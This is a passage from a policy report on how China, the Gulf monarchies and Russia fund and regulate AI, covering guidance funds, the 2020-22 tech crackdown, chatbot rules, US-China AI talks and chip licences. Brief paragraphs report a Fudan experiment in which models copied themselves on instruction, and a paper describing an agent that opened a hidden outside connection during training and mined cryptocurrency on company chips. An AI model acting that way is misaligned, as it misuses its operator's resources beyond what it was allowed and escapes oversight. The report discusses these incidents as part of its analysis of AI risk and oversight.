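Of the AI firms with both government and private investors, 71% got government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief on a study by Beraja and colleagues. Beraja and colleagues suggest that local officials know things about hometown firms that distant investors cannot see. When the officials invest, they also signal to other investors that the firm is worth considering.

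Faster growth does not prove that the officials chose well, because a small firm can double its output more easily than a large one, and a local government that owns part of a company may also buy its products or help it get loans. Growth also does not show that the money was well spent, and the Stanford brief leaves open whether the innovation was worth the cost.

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), an earlier study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined how the funds work across all industries. It counted 1,741 funds in early 2020 with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. They had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43%, so adding up official targets would give more than twice the amount actually raised. The center's shorter paper on the same research called the funds "no silver bullet" but warned against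 dismissing them.

The findings of both studies are consistent with many failures and a few important successes. Wang argues that Beijing may accept this trade-off. About 400 of China's 500 new electric-car ventures closed, but the companies that survived the price war could beat foreign rivals on cost. She sees the same pattern in AI, where competition has cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%. In her view, surplus capacity hurts investors but helps the government spread AI through the economy.

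### Cutting waste without slowing down

Every check described here tests whether China is getting enough for its money. The planning commission asks whether a data centre has customers, and the discipline inspectors check whether a manager stole. An official can satisfy both and still speed up the AI race, because cancelling a project frees its chips and cash for a better one. If a city drops an empty data centre and DeepSeek gets its chips, China wastes less and has a stronger frontier developer.

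Some controls on waste could unintentionally slow AI development. A commission that demands proof of customers may block computing power that developers would need two years later, and managers who fear investigation may avoid risky projects. Neither effect is visible in Rhodium's forecast, which has AI infrastructure spending rising by 103% in 2026 and passing 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

A shortage of money is more likely to slow the companies than any official check. ChinaTechNews reports that revenue from the Chinese companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of what the companies are spending on infrastructure. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium research, expects financing to limit China more than the shortage of advanced chips in the long run. But the state owns the companies' main lenders, so Chinese leaders can decide how long the lending continues. They could also slow the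 race by telling the banks to stop lending for the largest training centres. So far they have used the banks to direct more money into AI.

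## When China has restrained its technology companies

Chinese leaders now use state banks to fund AI, but from late 2020 to early 2022 they cracked down on some of the country's most valuable technology companies. Regulators stopped the world's largest share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The crackdown targeted risky lending, monopoly and careless handling of data. There is no public record of the government ordering a company to stop training an AI model because it was too dangerous, though the crackdown is the main evidence for the claim that an authoritarian government can simply order a halt.

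### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay and also arranged loans for its users. It planned to raise at least $34 billion by selling shares, which would start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. On October 24, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told a conference that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

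Officials also had a sound financial reason to halt Ant's share sale. Ant kept only about 2% of the loans on its own books and passed the rest to banks and investors, who would have taken most of the losses. Draft rules published on November 2 would have made online lenders supply at least 30% of any loan they shared with a bank. But regulators already knew how Ant lent money when they cleared the sale only weeks earlier, so Ma's speech probably affected the timing of the halt.

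In December 2020 the market regulator began investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants to sell only on its site. It reached a decision in under four months and set the fine at 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China:

455.7 billion yuan × 4% ≈ 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion)

Alibaba accepted the penalty and thanked the regulator. It had a formal right to appeal, but little reason to expect a Chinese court to rule against a campaign the leadership supported. In the United States, Google could contest every step of the search monopoly case that the government filed two months before the Alibaba investigation began, and a judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025.

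The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on June 30, 2021, reportedly after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had suggested that it wait. Two days later the CAC announced a review of Didi's data security, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove the app. Existing customers could keep using it, but Didi could not sign up new ones for eighteen months. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan the following month.

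In the summer of 2021, officials also banned companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which wiped out most of a large industry. They limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week. Neither decision required a vote, and parents, employees and shareholders could not block either one.

Shareholders could still sell, and Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Alibaba was worth over $800 billion in October 2020 and less than $200 billion two years later. Lockdowns, rising American interest rates and the threat of removal from American exchanges also hurt share prices, so the crackdown caused only part of the loss.

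The retreat began on March 16, 2022, when Vice Premier Liu He responded to another market slump by promising to finish the campaign soon and to favour policies that helped markets. The Politburo repeated the message in April. In July 2023 regulators closed Ant's case with a fine of about 7.1 billion yuan but did not revive its share sale. In February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders.

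AI development continued throughout. In June 2021, between the Alibaba fine and the action against Didi, the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which it presented as the world's largest AI model.

### Why regulation swings between lax and harsh

In *High Wire*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) traces these swings to how China's government is organised. The three parts of her "dynamic pyramid model" are hierarchy, volatility and fragility. She explains in Tech Policy Press' *How China Regulates Tech* that she wanted a framework that would outlast the frequent changes in laws and the intensity of enforcement.

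A few top leaders in China set policy, but they depend on the agencies below them for information and enforcement. While the leaders want growth, an agency that punishes a successful company risks appearing to oppose them, so it tends to leave problems alone. When the leaders signal a change, agencies have strong incentives to act fast and harshly, because doing so proves their loyalty and wins them authority over rival agencies. Courts and companies can do little to slow them down. If the economic damage is greater than the leaders wanted, they tell the agencies to ease off, and the problems can build up again.

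Merger review illustrates the lax phase. Many Chinese internet companies raised foreign money through a variable interest entity, a set of contracts that gives foreign shareholders a claim on profits without ownership of the Chinese business. The legal status of these contracts was doubtful. Zhang says in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the commerce ministry therefore avoided examining mergers involving these companies, and the companies gained a great deal of market power. An agency with clear authority and nothing to fear might have acted years before 2020.

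Zhang's model explains two episodes better than the theory that Xi planned the campaign to move money out of shopping apps and into strategic industries. A deliberate plan does not explain why officials had to rescue the market in 2022. It also does not explain what happened after December 2023, when draft limits on spending in video games cut about $80 billion from the value of Tencent and NetEase and the regulator soon removed the draft from its website. Other results do fit a plan, since Zhang finds that private companies retreated, the state advanced and investors turned from consumer businesses to the technologies China needs to overtake the United States. But leaders may have welcomed some effects they had not planned.

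Regulators have since been easy on AI to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones, according to the exchange with Zhang in The Strategist. If her model holds, a harsh phase could follow, most likely after an accident or scandal too visible for the leadership to ignore. A crackdown at that point would protect poorly against the dangers that worry AI researchers most, because the first serious accident might be hard to reverse.

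### Speech first, then users

China regulated AI earlier than most countries. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm can shape public opinion or mobilise people has had to register it with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The company must describe how the algorithm works and what it is for, and submit its own assessment of the algorithm's risks. The main concern is speech and social stability, because an app that decides what hundreds of millions of people read could help spread a protest. Companies and the public could comment on the draft rules, but no elected body had to approve them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that officials can reuse the register for later rules, which may prove more important than its original purpose.

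The Cyberspace Administration of China published strict draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final rules, which six other agencies also signed, were much milder.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covered development as well as use | Exempts models that the developer does not offer to the public in mainland China |
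| Accuracy | Developers must ensure that training data and output are true | Developers must take effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Banned content | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Correct the model and tell the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No general requirement in these measures |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |

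Chinese companies and scholars had warned that no developer could guarantee that a model's output would be true, and agencies responsible for growth had joined the drafting. They could object because the leadership also wanted a strong AI industry. That did not allow anyone to object to censorship itself, and the final measures still require models to uphold "core socialist values". The narrower security assessment also changed less than the wording suggests, since most public chatbots can influence opinion and so still need one.

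The technical guidance of February 2024 lists 31 risks that a developer must test for, starting with content that threatens the political system and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The list does not include a model's ability to hack computers or escape its developer's control. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials were also testing models at companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, with many questions about politics and Xi.

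Labelling rules followed in September 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a label people can notice, and the file's metadata must record where the content came from. Platforms must check for both. The rules address deception and rumours, and apply equally to weak and powerful models. During the public consultation, platforms could object to the cost of the rules but not to the principle of labelling.

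#### Chatbots that act like people

The July 2026 rules cover AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists security risks and emotional dependence among the reasons for the rules. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* adds manipulation and psychological harm, especially to children and older people, which earlier rules barely addressed. Providers must spot dangers to users, respond promptly, and give users an easy way to leave a conversation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Providers that break the rules can be liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

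The public had until January 25, 2026 to comment on the draft, according to AI Spectrum India's *China releases draft rules for AI-powered human-like interaction services*. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that five agencies published the final text on April 10. Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor's blog and a weak source, says the final rules left out customer service bots and productivity tools. If so, businesses won a concession, as they had in 2023.

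The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing to disable customised human-like agents before the July 15 deadline. Beijing could therefore make two large AI developers withdraw a product, much as it had forced Didi's app out of the stores. But the rules apply to friendly chatbots even if they are built on old models, and probably do not cover far more capable systems that write code.

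#### No general law

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. In October 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article took effect in January 2026 and promises to support research and improve risk monitoring and safety supervision. No general AI law appears to have followed in 2026.

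A general law would normally go through several readings, during which legislators, companies and scholars could ask for changes. Ministries can issue "interim measures" more quickly and with less debate. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but officials can also loosen the rules without asking the legislature.

### Has Beijing slowed a more capable model?

Safety was probably not the reason China restrained its technology companies. None of China's main AI rules limits how capable a model may become, and most apply only once a company offers the model to the public.

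| Rule | Start | Main purpose | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | March 2022 | Control of speech and social mobilisation | After launch |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Control of speech; protection of users and data | Mainly at public launch |
| Content labels | September 2025 | Preventing deception and rumours | When people make or share content |
| Ethics review | Issued March 2026 | Preventing harm to people | When AI work may pose ethical risks |
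| Human-like services | July 2026 | Protecting users and national security | While the service operates |

Delaying a chatbot's launch may do little to slow its development. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the whole public until officials approved it at the end of August. Meanwhile, Baidu kept working on the underlying model and announced an improved version, Ernie 3.5, in June.

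The ethics rules could go further because they apply to research and development. Latham & Watkins explains that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up committees to review it. Outside experts must examine some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. A committee could in principle stop a project, but its members may work for the organisation that wants to continue. No committee is known to have halted the training of a frontier model.

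Beijing may have slowed its developers more through its chip policy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. A year later, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the stronger H200 while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Chinese companies train on weaker chips because officials discourage imports, the state is holding back its own frontier AI to reduce its dependence on American suppliers. That restraint will end as Chinese chips improve, regardless of how dangerous the models are by then.

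Beijing could have secretly ordered a company to halt development, since the government does not have to publish its instructions to companies. But Chinese developers have kept releasing stronger models at short intervals, and a leading company would struggle to hide a long halt from customers and competitors. The crackdown proves that Beijing can stop a company. No case has yet tested whether officials could tell when a training run had become dangerous, and whether they would give up the economic benefits of continuing.

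### What officials and scientists say about the danger

Chinese leaders acknowledge the risks of AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. At Davos that January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, saying that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

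A second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A national standards committee produced it with the CAC's guidance. The safeguards it recommends are voluntary, unlike the rules on public speech. Officials may later turn parts of it into binding standards, as they have with other technical guidance.

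Some Chinese scientists want firmer limits. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing in proposing "red lines" for AI. These included bans on systems helping people build weapons of mass destruction and on systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine out of ten. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to replicate, so the experiment did not test whether they would escape on their own.

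In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation working on AI safety, published a framework for managing these risks. Under it, a developer would measure a model's dangerous abilities, add safeguards if they reached a "yellow line", and suspend development or use if they crossed a "red line". The suspension rule comes close to the conditional halt that Chinese law lacks, but the framework is voluntary.

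Others in China see delay as the greater danger. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has argued that failing to develop AI would be the biggest threat to security. The government's spending decisions are closer to his view. Scientists can publicly warn about runaway AI because the subject does not challenge the Party's authority and their warnings support official calls for international cooperation. They would have less freedom to accuse a particular ministry of ignoring a dangerous model.

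### How Beijing would find out about an accident

An order to stop helps only if someone knows something has gone wrong. In July 2022 an anonymous seller offered records on about a billion people, apparently copied from a Shanghai police database. Chinese censors blocked discussion of the leak on social media, so the people affected learned little and outsiders could not pressure the officials responsible. An engineer who told reporters about an AI accident could lose their career, or be prosecuted if the authorities called the information a state secret.

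Beijing can learn what its companies are doing without relying on the press. Large private companies have internal Party committees. In 2021 a state-owned investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. The Cyberspace Administration of China can test models directly with questions and demand company records without first going to court. Since November 2025 network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The American FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents.

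This access might make up for the missing press if companies reported everything and officials passed it on. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software that runs on servers around the world. He told the American foundation that maintains the software, which is normal practice. Chinese rules also required the company to inform the industry ministry within two days, but the ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The punishment probably taught other companies to report, but the legal duty alone had not been enough even at one of the most closely watched companies in China.

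The bigger weakness may lie inside the government. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who kept early cases of Covid-19 out of that system. On January 3, 2020, the police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues. A journalist or an independent doctors' association could have bypassed those officials. The comparison isn't exact, because AI companies deal with central regulators more often than a Wuhan hospital does, but the officials who receive the companies' reports also have AI growth targets to meet.

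Scientific publishing is one way the public still learns about problems at Chinese AI companies. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from late 2025 by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes an AI agent that, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall alerted the security team. The researchers were free to leave the episode out of the paper, and a company that expected punishment might have done so.

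Direct access to companies gives Chinese leaders a better view of routine business than many Western governments have, but it is a less reliable way to learn of bad news. Companies in open countries also hide accidents, but outsiders there have a better chance of exposing them.

### Talking to Washington about accidents

In September 2026, the United States and China began talks on AI that could give each government another source of information. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue in New York, as part of trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "Super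 Intelligence" and the Chinese government to AI.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither side promised to slow development or let the other inspect its companies. Bessent expected later sessions to cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

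A warning channel depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how bad an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggests that an agent breaking into websites in either country could qualify. China's cybersecurity incident rules might already cover such a break-in, but perhaps not a strange result that a company noticed in training before any damage occurred.

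Each government also has reasons not to warn the other. A warning could reveal a secret project or a weakness, and the other side might use it to demand more restrictions. Chris McGuire, the former American official who criticised the chip licences, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still expects the talks to help both governments understand the risks.

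On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could be more useful than the hotline, because a test can find a dangerous ability before it causes an incident. But officials would have to share enough detail to help the other side test its models without teaching a rival how to build the same ability.

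Xi told President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that they should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even a firm promise would apply only to how armies use AI, so companies could still build more powerful models.

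The two governments scheduled their next AI session for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place.

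## Gulf sovereign wealth and Russia's state programme

China's leaders can draw on their own AI companies, chipmakers and banks, but most authoritarian governments cannot. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have oil money and cheap electricity but depend on American chips and models, so US officials can block projects that no one there is allowed to question. Russia has skilled programmers and a rich state bank, but war and sanctions have left its AI programme short of money and chips.

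### Who controls the Gulf's AI money

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In the Gulf monarchies, the ruling family usually runs it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother, controls the AI company G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He also chairs MGX, an AI investment firm. Its founding partners were G42 and the state fund Mubadala (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which managed more than $900 billion at the end of 2024, and Humain, the AI company PIF set up in May 2025.

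The people who might supervise these investments also help make them. MGX's board includes Jassem Al Zaabi, the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department, according to Khaleej Times in *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). The Saudi crown prince chairs both the PIF and the economic council that has overseen it since 2015.

Unlike an ordinary sovereign wealth fund, MGX also invests other people's money. It closed a $49 billion fund in mid-2026 with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, and plans to spend around $10 billion a year, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. Those investors can ask for accounts and stay out of the next fund, which gives them more power over MGX than Emirati citizens have. But they are likely to ask about returns, and faster AI development may be what they invested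 for.

#### What the assemblies may ask

The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the Federal National Council's forty members, and citizens whom the rulers have placed on a voters' list elect the other half. The council can question federal ministers and debate the federal budget, but the cabinet may stop any discussion it considers contrary to the country's highest interests. The council has even less oversight of MGX, because Abu Dhabi's oil wealth belongs to the emirate and does not pass through the federal budget.

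The Saudi king appoints all 150 members of the Shura Council. The council may review the annual reports of government bodies and request that an official appear before it, but it cannot refuse money for an AI investment. The king issues the budget by decree and has the last word when the council and the cabinet disagree.

The public learns little about MGX. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), an announcement from the state news agency, names the directors who attended and some of the deals they reviewed. It mentions a plan to sell some holdings early. It leaves out how much MGX put into each company, how large its stakes are, and whether any director disagreed.

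The PIF publishes more, partly because it borrows from international bond investors who expect annual accounts. US securities law also requires it to report its holdings of US-listed shares every quarter, so Saudis can learn about some of their fund's investments from US filings. This requirement does not cover stakes in private companies. Until recently, those included all the leading American AI developers that were not part of a larger listed group.

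### Stakes in American AI companies

The amounts below are the totals for each funding round, except Humain's, which is the figure the company announced in February 2026. NDTV and WAM describe MGX's deals, and *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) covers the other investors in Anthropic.

| Company | Gulf investors | Main deals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Co-led a $122 billion round in March |
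| Anthropic | MGX, Abu Dhabi Investment Council, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund | MGX co-led a $30 billion round in February and joined a $65 billion round in May |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX, Humain | MGX joined a $20 billion round in January; Humain invested $3 billion |
| Databricks, a data and AI company | MGX | Joined a $5 billion round |

Fitzgerald reports that MGX had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion on Anthropic when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. MGX also backs data centres in the United States and owns part of TikTok's American business. It invests in several competing developers, so it can profit whichever of them wins and has little financial reason to want any of them to slow down.

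The Emirati state is also a customer. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced a partnership on November 2 to use OpenAI's models in oil production, and that Abu Dhabi investment bodies agreed to use the models for financial analysis and public administration.

None of this gives Abu Dhabi control over Anthropic. A company the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Any influence MGX has is more likely to come from its ability to fund the next round.

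#### Why Anthropic took the money

Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators" but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule to run a business by, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

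His main reason was competition. WIRED, which obtained the message, reported that he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He still opposed building large training clusters in the region because they could put powerful AI directly in the hands of authoritarian governments, which he thought a purely financial stake would not do. But he conceded that the hope of further investment could give the funders some soft power over the company.

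In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI, without mentioning that an authoritarian monarchy owned part of the company. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, calls this a double standard. Biddle is right that Anthropic should have told readers. But the omission does not make Abu Dhabi's government as dangerous as China's, since Abu Dhabi needs American chips to build a rival to Claude and Chinese developers have alternatives.

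A deeper problem with Amodei's reasoning is that every company can justify accepting the money by saying its competitors will. Together they then bring far more capital into the race than they could have raised otherwise. The sums also grew quickly, and seven months after the message MGX was helping to lead a $30 billion round. Anthropic's stock market listing should reduce the soft power that worried Amodei, because the company can now raise money from almost anyone.

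### The campus outside Abu Dhabi

The UAE-US AI Campus is planned to hold up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

Sources disagree about how much capacity the cost estimate covers. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies the minister's figure to the full 5 gigawatts, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Reuters is probably right, since $6 billion per gigawatt would not even cover the chips.

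| Part of the project | Capacity | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Nearly finished |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 megawatts | To follow within the first phase |
| Rest of the campus | 4 gigawatts | On paper, and under revision |

By August G42's data centre company, Khazna, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In October the first 200 megawatts were almost complete, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, so the campus probably still had no working capacity. Officials had promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but the buildings described in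 the other reports could supply only 200.

Running the whole campus at full power for a year would take a great deal of electricity:

5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 terawatt-hours

The Emirates consumed about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, so the campus would add a quarter to national demand. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. The National considers this the country's real advantage over the United States, where projects can wait years for a connection. No Emirati town can hold a vote on the campus, whereas dozens of American towns voted on data centres in November.

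Iran has done more than any domestic body to change the plan for Stargate UAE. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces released a video that marked Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Four people told Reuters that the later stages will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering air defences and putting some buildings underground. Dispersal would raise costs and might make large training runs less efficient, because they work best when the chips are close together.

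### A check from Washington

The main outside check on the campus is that its chips need American export licences. Reuters reports that the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for access to the chips. The framework the two governments announced in May 2025 also commits the Emirates to prevent diversion of American technology and to finance US data centres at least as large as its own.

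The Commerce Department then held back licences for Nvidia while pressing Abu Dhabi to settle its American investments, according to press reports in the autumn of 2025. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The Emirati ambassador said the first chips for Abu Dhabi had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

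A licence can closely control the pace of the campus's growth. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, needs about 2 kilowatts, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 megawatts, or about a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. To fill the rest, G42 would have to get another licence or rent the space to American companies with their own licences.

The published conditions mostly protect American interests, aiming to keep chips away from China and bring investment to the United States. They don't limit how capable a model may become or how the Emirati government may use AI to watch its residents. An official in Washington can stop the project but has no duty to ask the questions that an independent Emirati parliament might ask.

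Congress has had some influence. In January 2024 Representative Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House China committee, asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42 because of its alleged links to Chinese military companies. G42 denied the allegations, and within weeks news came out that it had sold its Chinese investments. Gallagher's letter was only part of the pressure, since G42 had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. The proposed Chip Security Act would let American officials track chips sent to the Gulf.

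#### The Trump family's Emirati partners

This outside check depends on a president whose family does business with Tahnoun, who wants the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that a company backed by Tahnoun had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, reportedly signed the agreement four days before the inauguration in January 2025, and $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies.

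MGX was involved in a second deal. In 2025 it used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars behind it and keep the interest. At an interest rate of 4%, that would be worth $80 million a year for as long as the tokens remained in use:

$2 billion × 4% = $80 million

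Democrats suspect that this money helped Abu Dhabi get its chips. The two governments announced the campus four months after the reported share purchase, which makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove an exchange. President Trump said that he had not known about the stake and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty denied any connection with chip policy. The administration could justify the chip deal on other grounds, such as drawing the Emirates away from Chinese suppliers.

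In February 2026 Representative Ro Khanna asked World Liberty for documents, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked the Treasury to consider a national security review of the stake. As members of the minority, they could not compel an answer. In June 2025 Senator Chris Murphy, who objected to the family's Gulf deals, had forced votes on blocking arms sales to the Emirates and Qatar, but the Senate refused to block them.

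Democrats can issue subpoenas from January, and World Liberty, as an American company, would have to comply or challenge them in court. Tahnoun and MGX's records in Abu Dhabi are much harder to reach, so Congress may learn what the Trump family received without learning what its partner expected in return.

### Russia's small budget and large bank

Russia's AI programme has never had funding on the Gulf's scale. The federal AI project for 2021 to 2024 had a planned budget of about 31 billion roubles, of which roughly 25 billion came from the state. At the 2021 exchange rate, that was about $430 million over four years. MGX plans to invest more than twenty times as much in one year. Since 2025, AI has been part of a wider national project called Data Economy, which also pays for internet access and government software, so its total budget is a poor guide to AI spending.

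The state's main AI developer is Sberbank, a bank in which the government holds half the shares plus one. It built Russia's best-known supercomputers for AI and launched the chatbot GigaChat in 2023. Sberbank earned about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, some fifty times the funding for the entire four-year AI project, and its managers and supervisory board decide how much of that to spend on AI. The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, has chaired that board, so the person who prepares the federal budget could also supervise spending outside it. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, does not vote on Sberbank's investments. Minority shareholders can read the bank's accounts, though it has published less since the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

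Military AI spending is harder to trace. Independent estimates put the classified part of planned federal spending for 2025 at close to a third, well above the share before the war. The Duma considers those items in closed session, and a small commission of deputies examines the details. In 2022 the finance ministry also stopped publishing much of its data on actual spending. The defence ministry set up an AI department that year, but outsiders cannot tell what it costs. Official figures therefore understate total AI spending, perhaps by a lot.

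Even with a secret budget, Russia has difficulty getting advanced AI chips. Sberbank's Christofari Neo supercomputer, unveiled in 2021, used Nvidia processors. In March 2022 Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, and Taiwan's TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers. Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said in 2023 that AI chips were the hardest equipment to replace. Some chips still reach Russia through other countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped about $300 million worth of servers there, some with advanced Nvidia chips. That is a large purchase for Russia, but smugglers cannot easily supply a data-centre campus that needs hundreds of thousands of matching chips and regular repairs.

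The war takes people and money too. Russia's digital minister told the Duma in December 2022 that about 100,000 technology workers had left the country that year. Planned defence spending reached about 13.5 trillion roubles in 2025, around a third of the federal budget. To contain the inflation that followed, the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21%. At that rate, a company borrowing 10 billion roubles for a data centre would owe at least 2.1 billion a year in interest.

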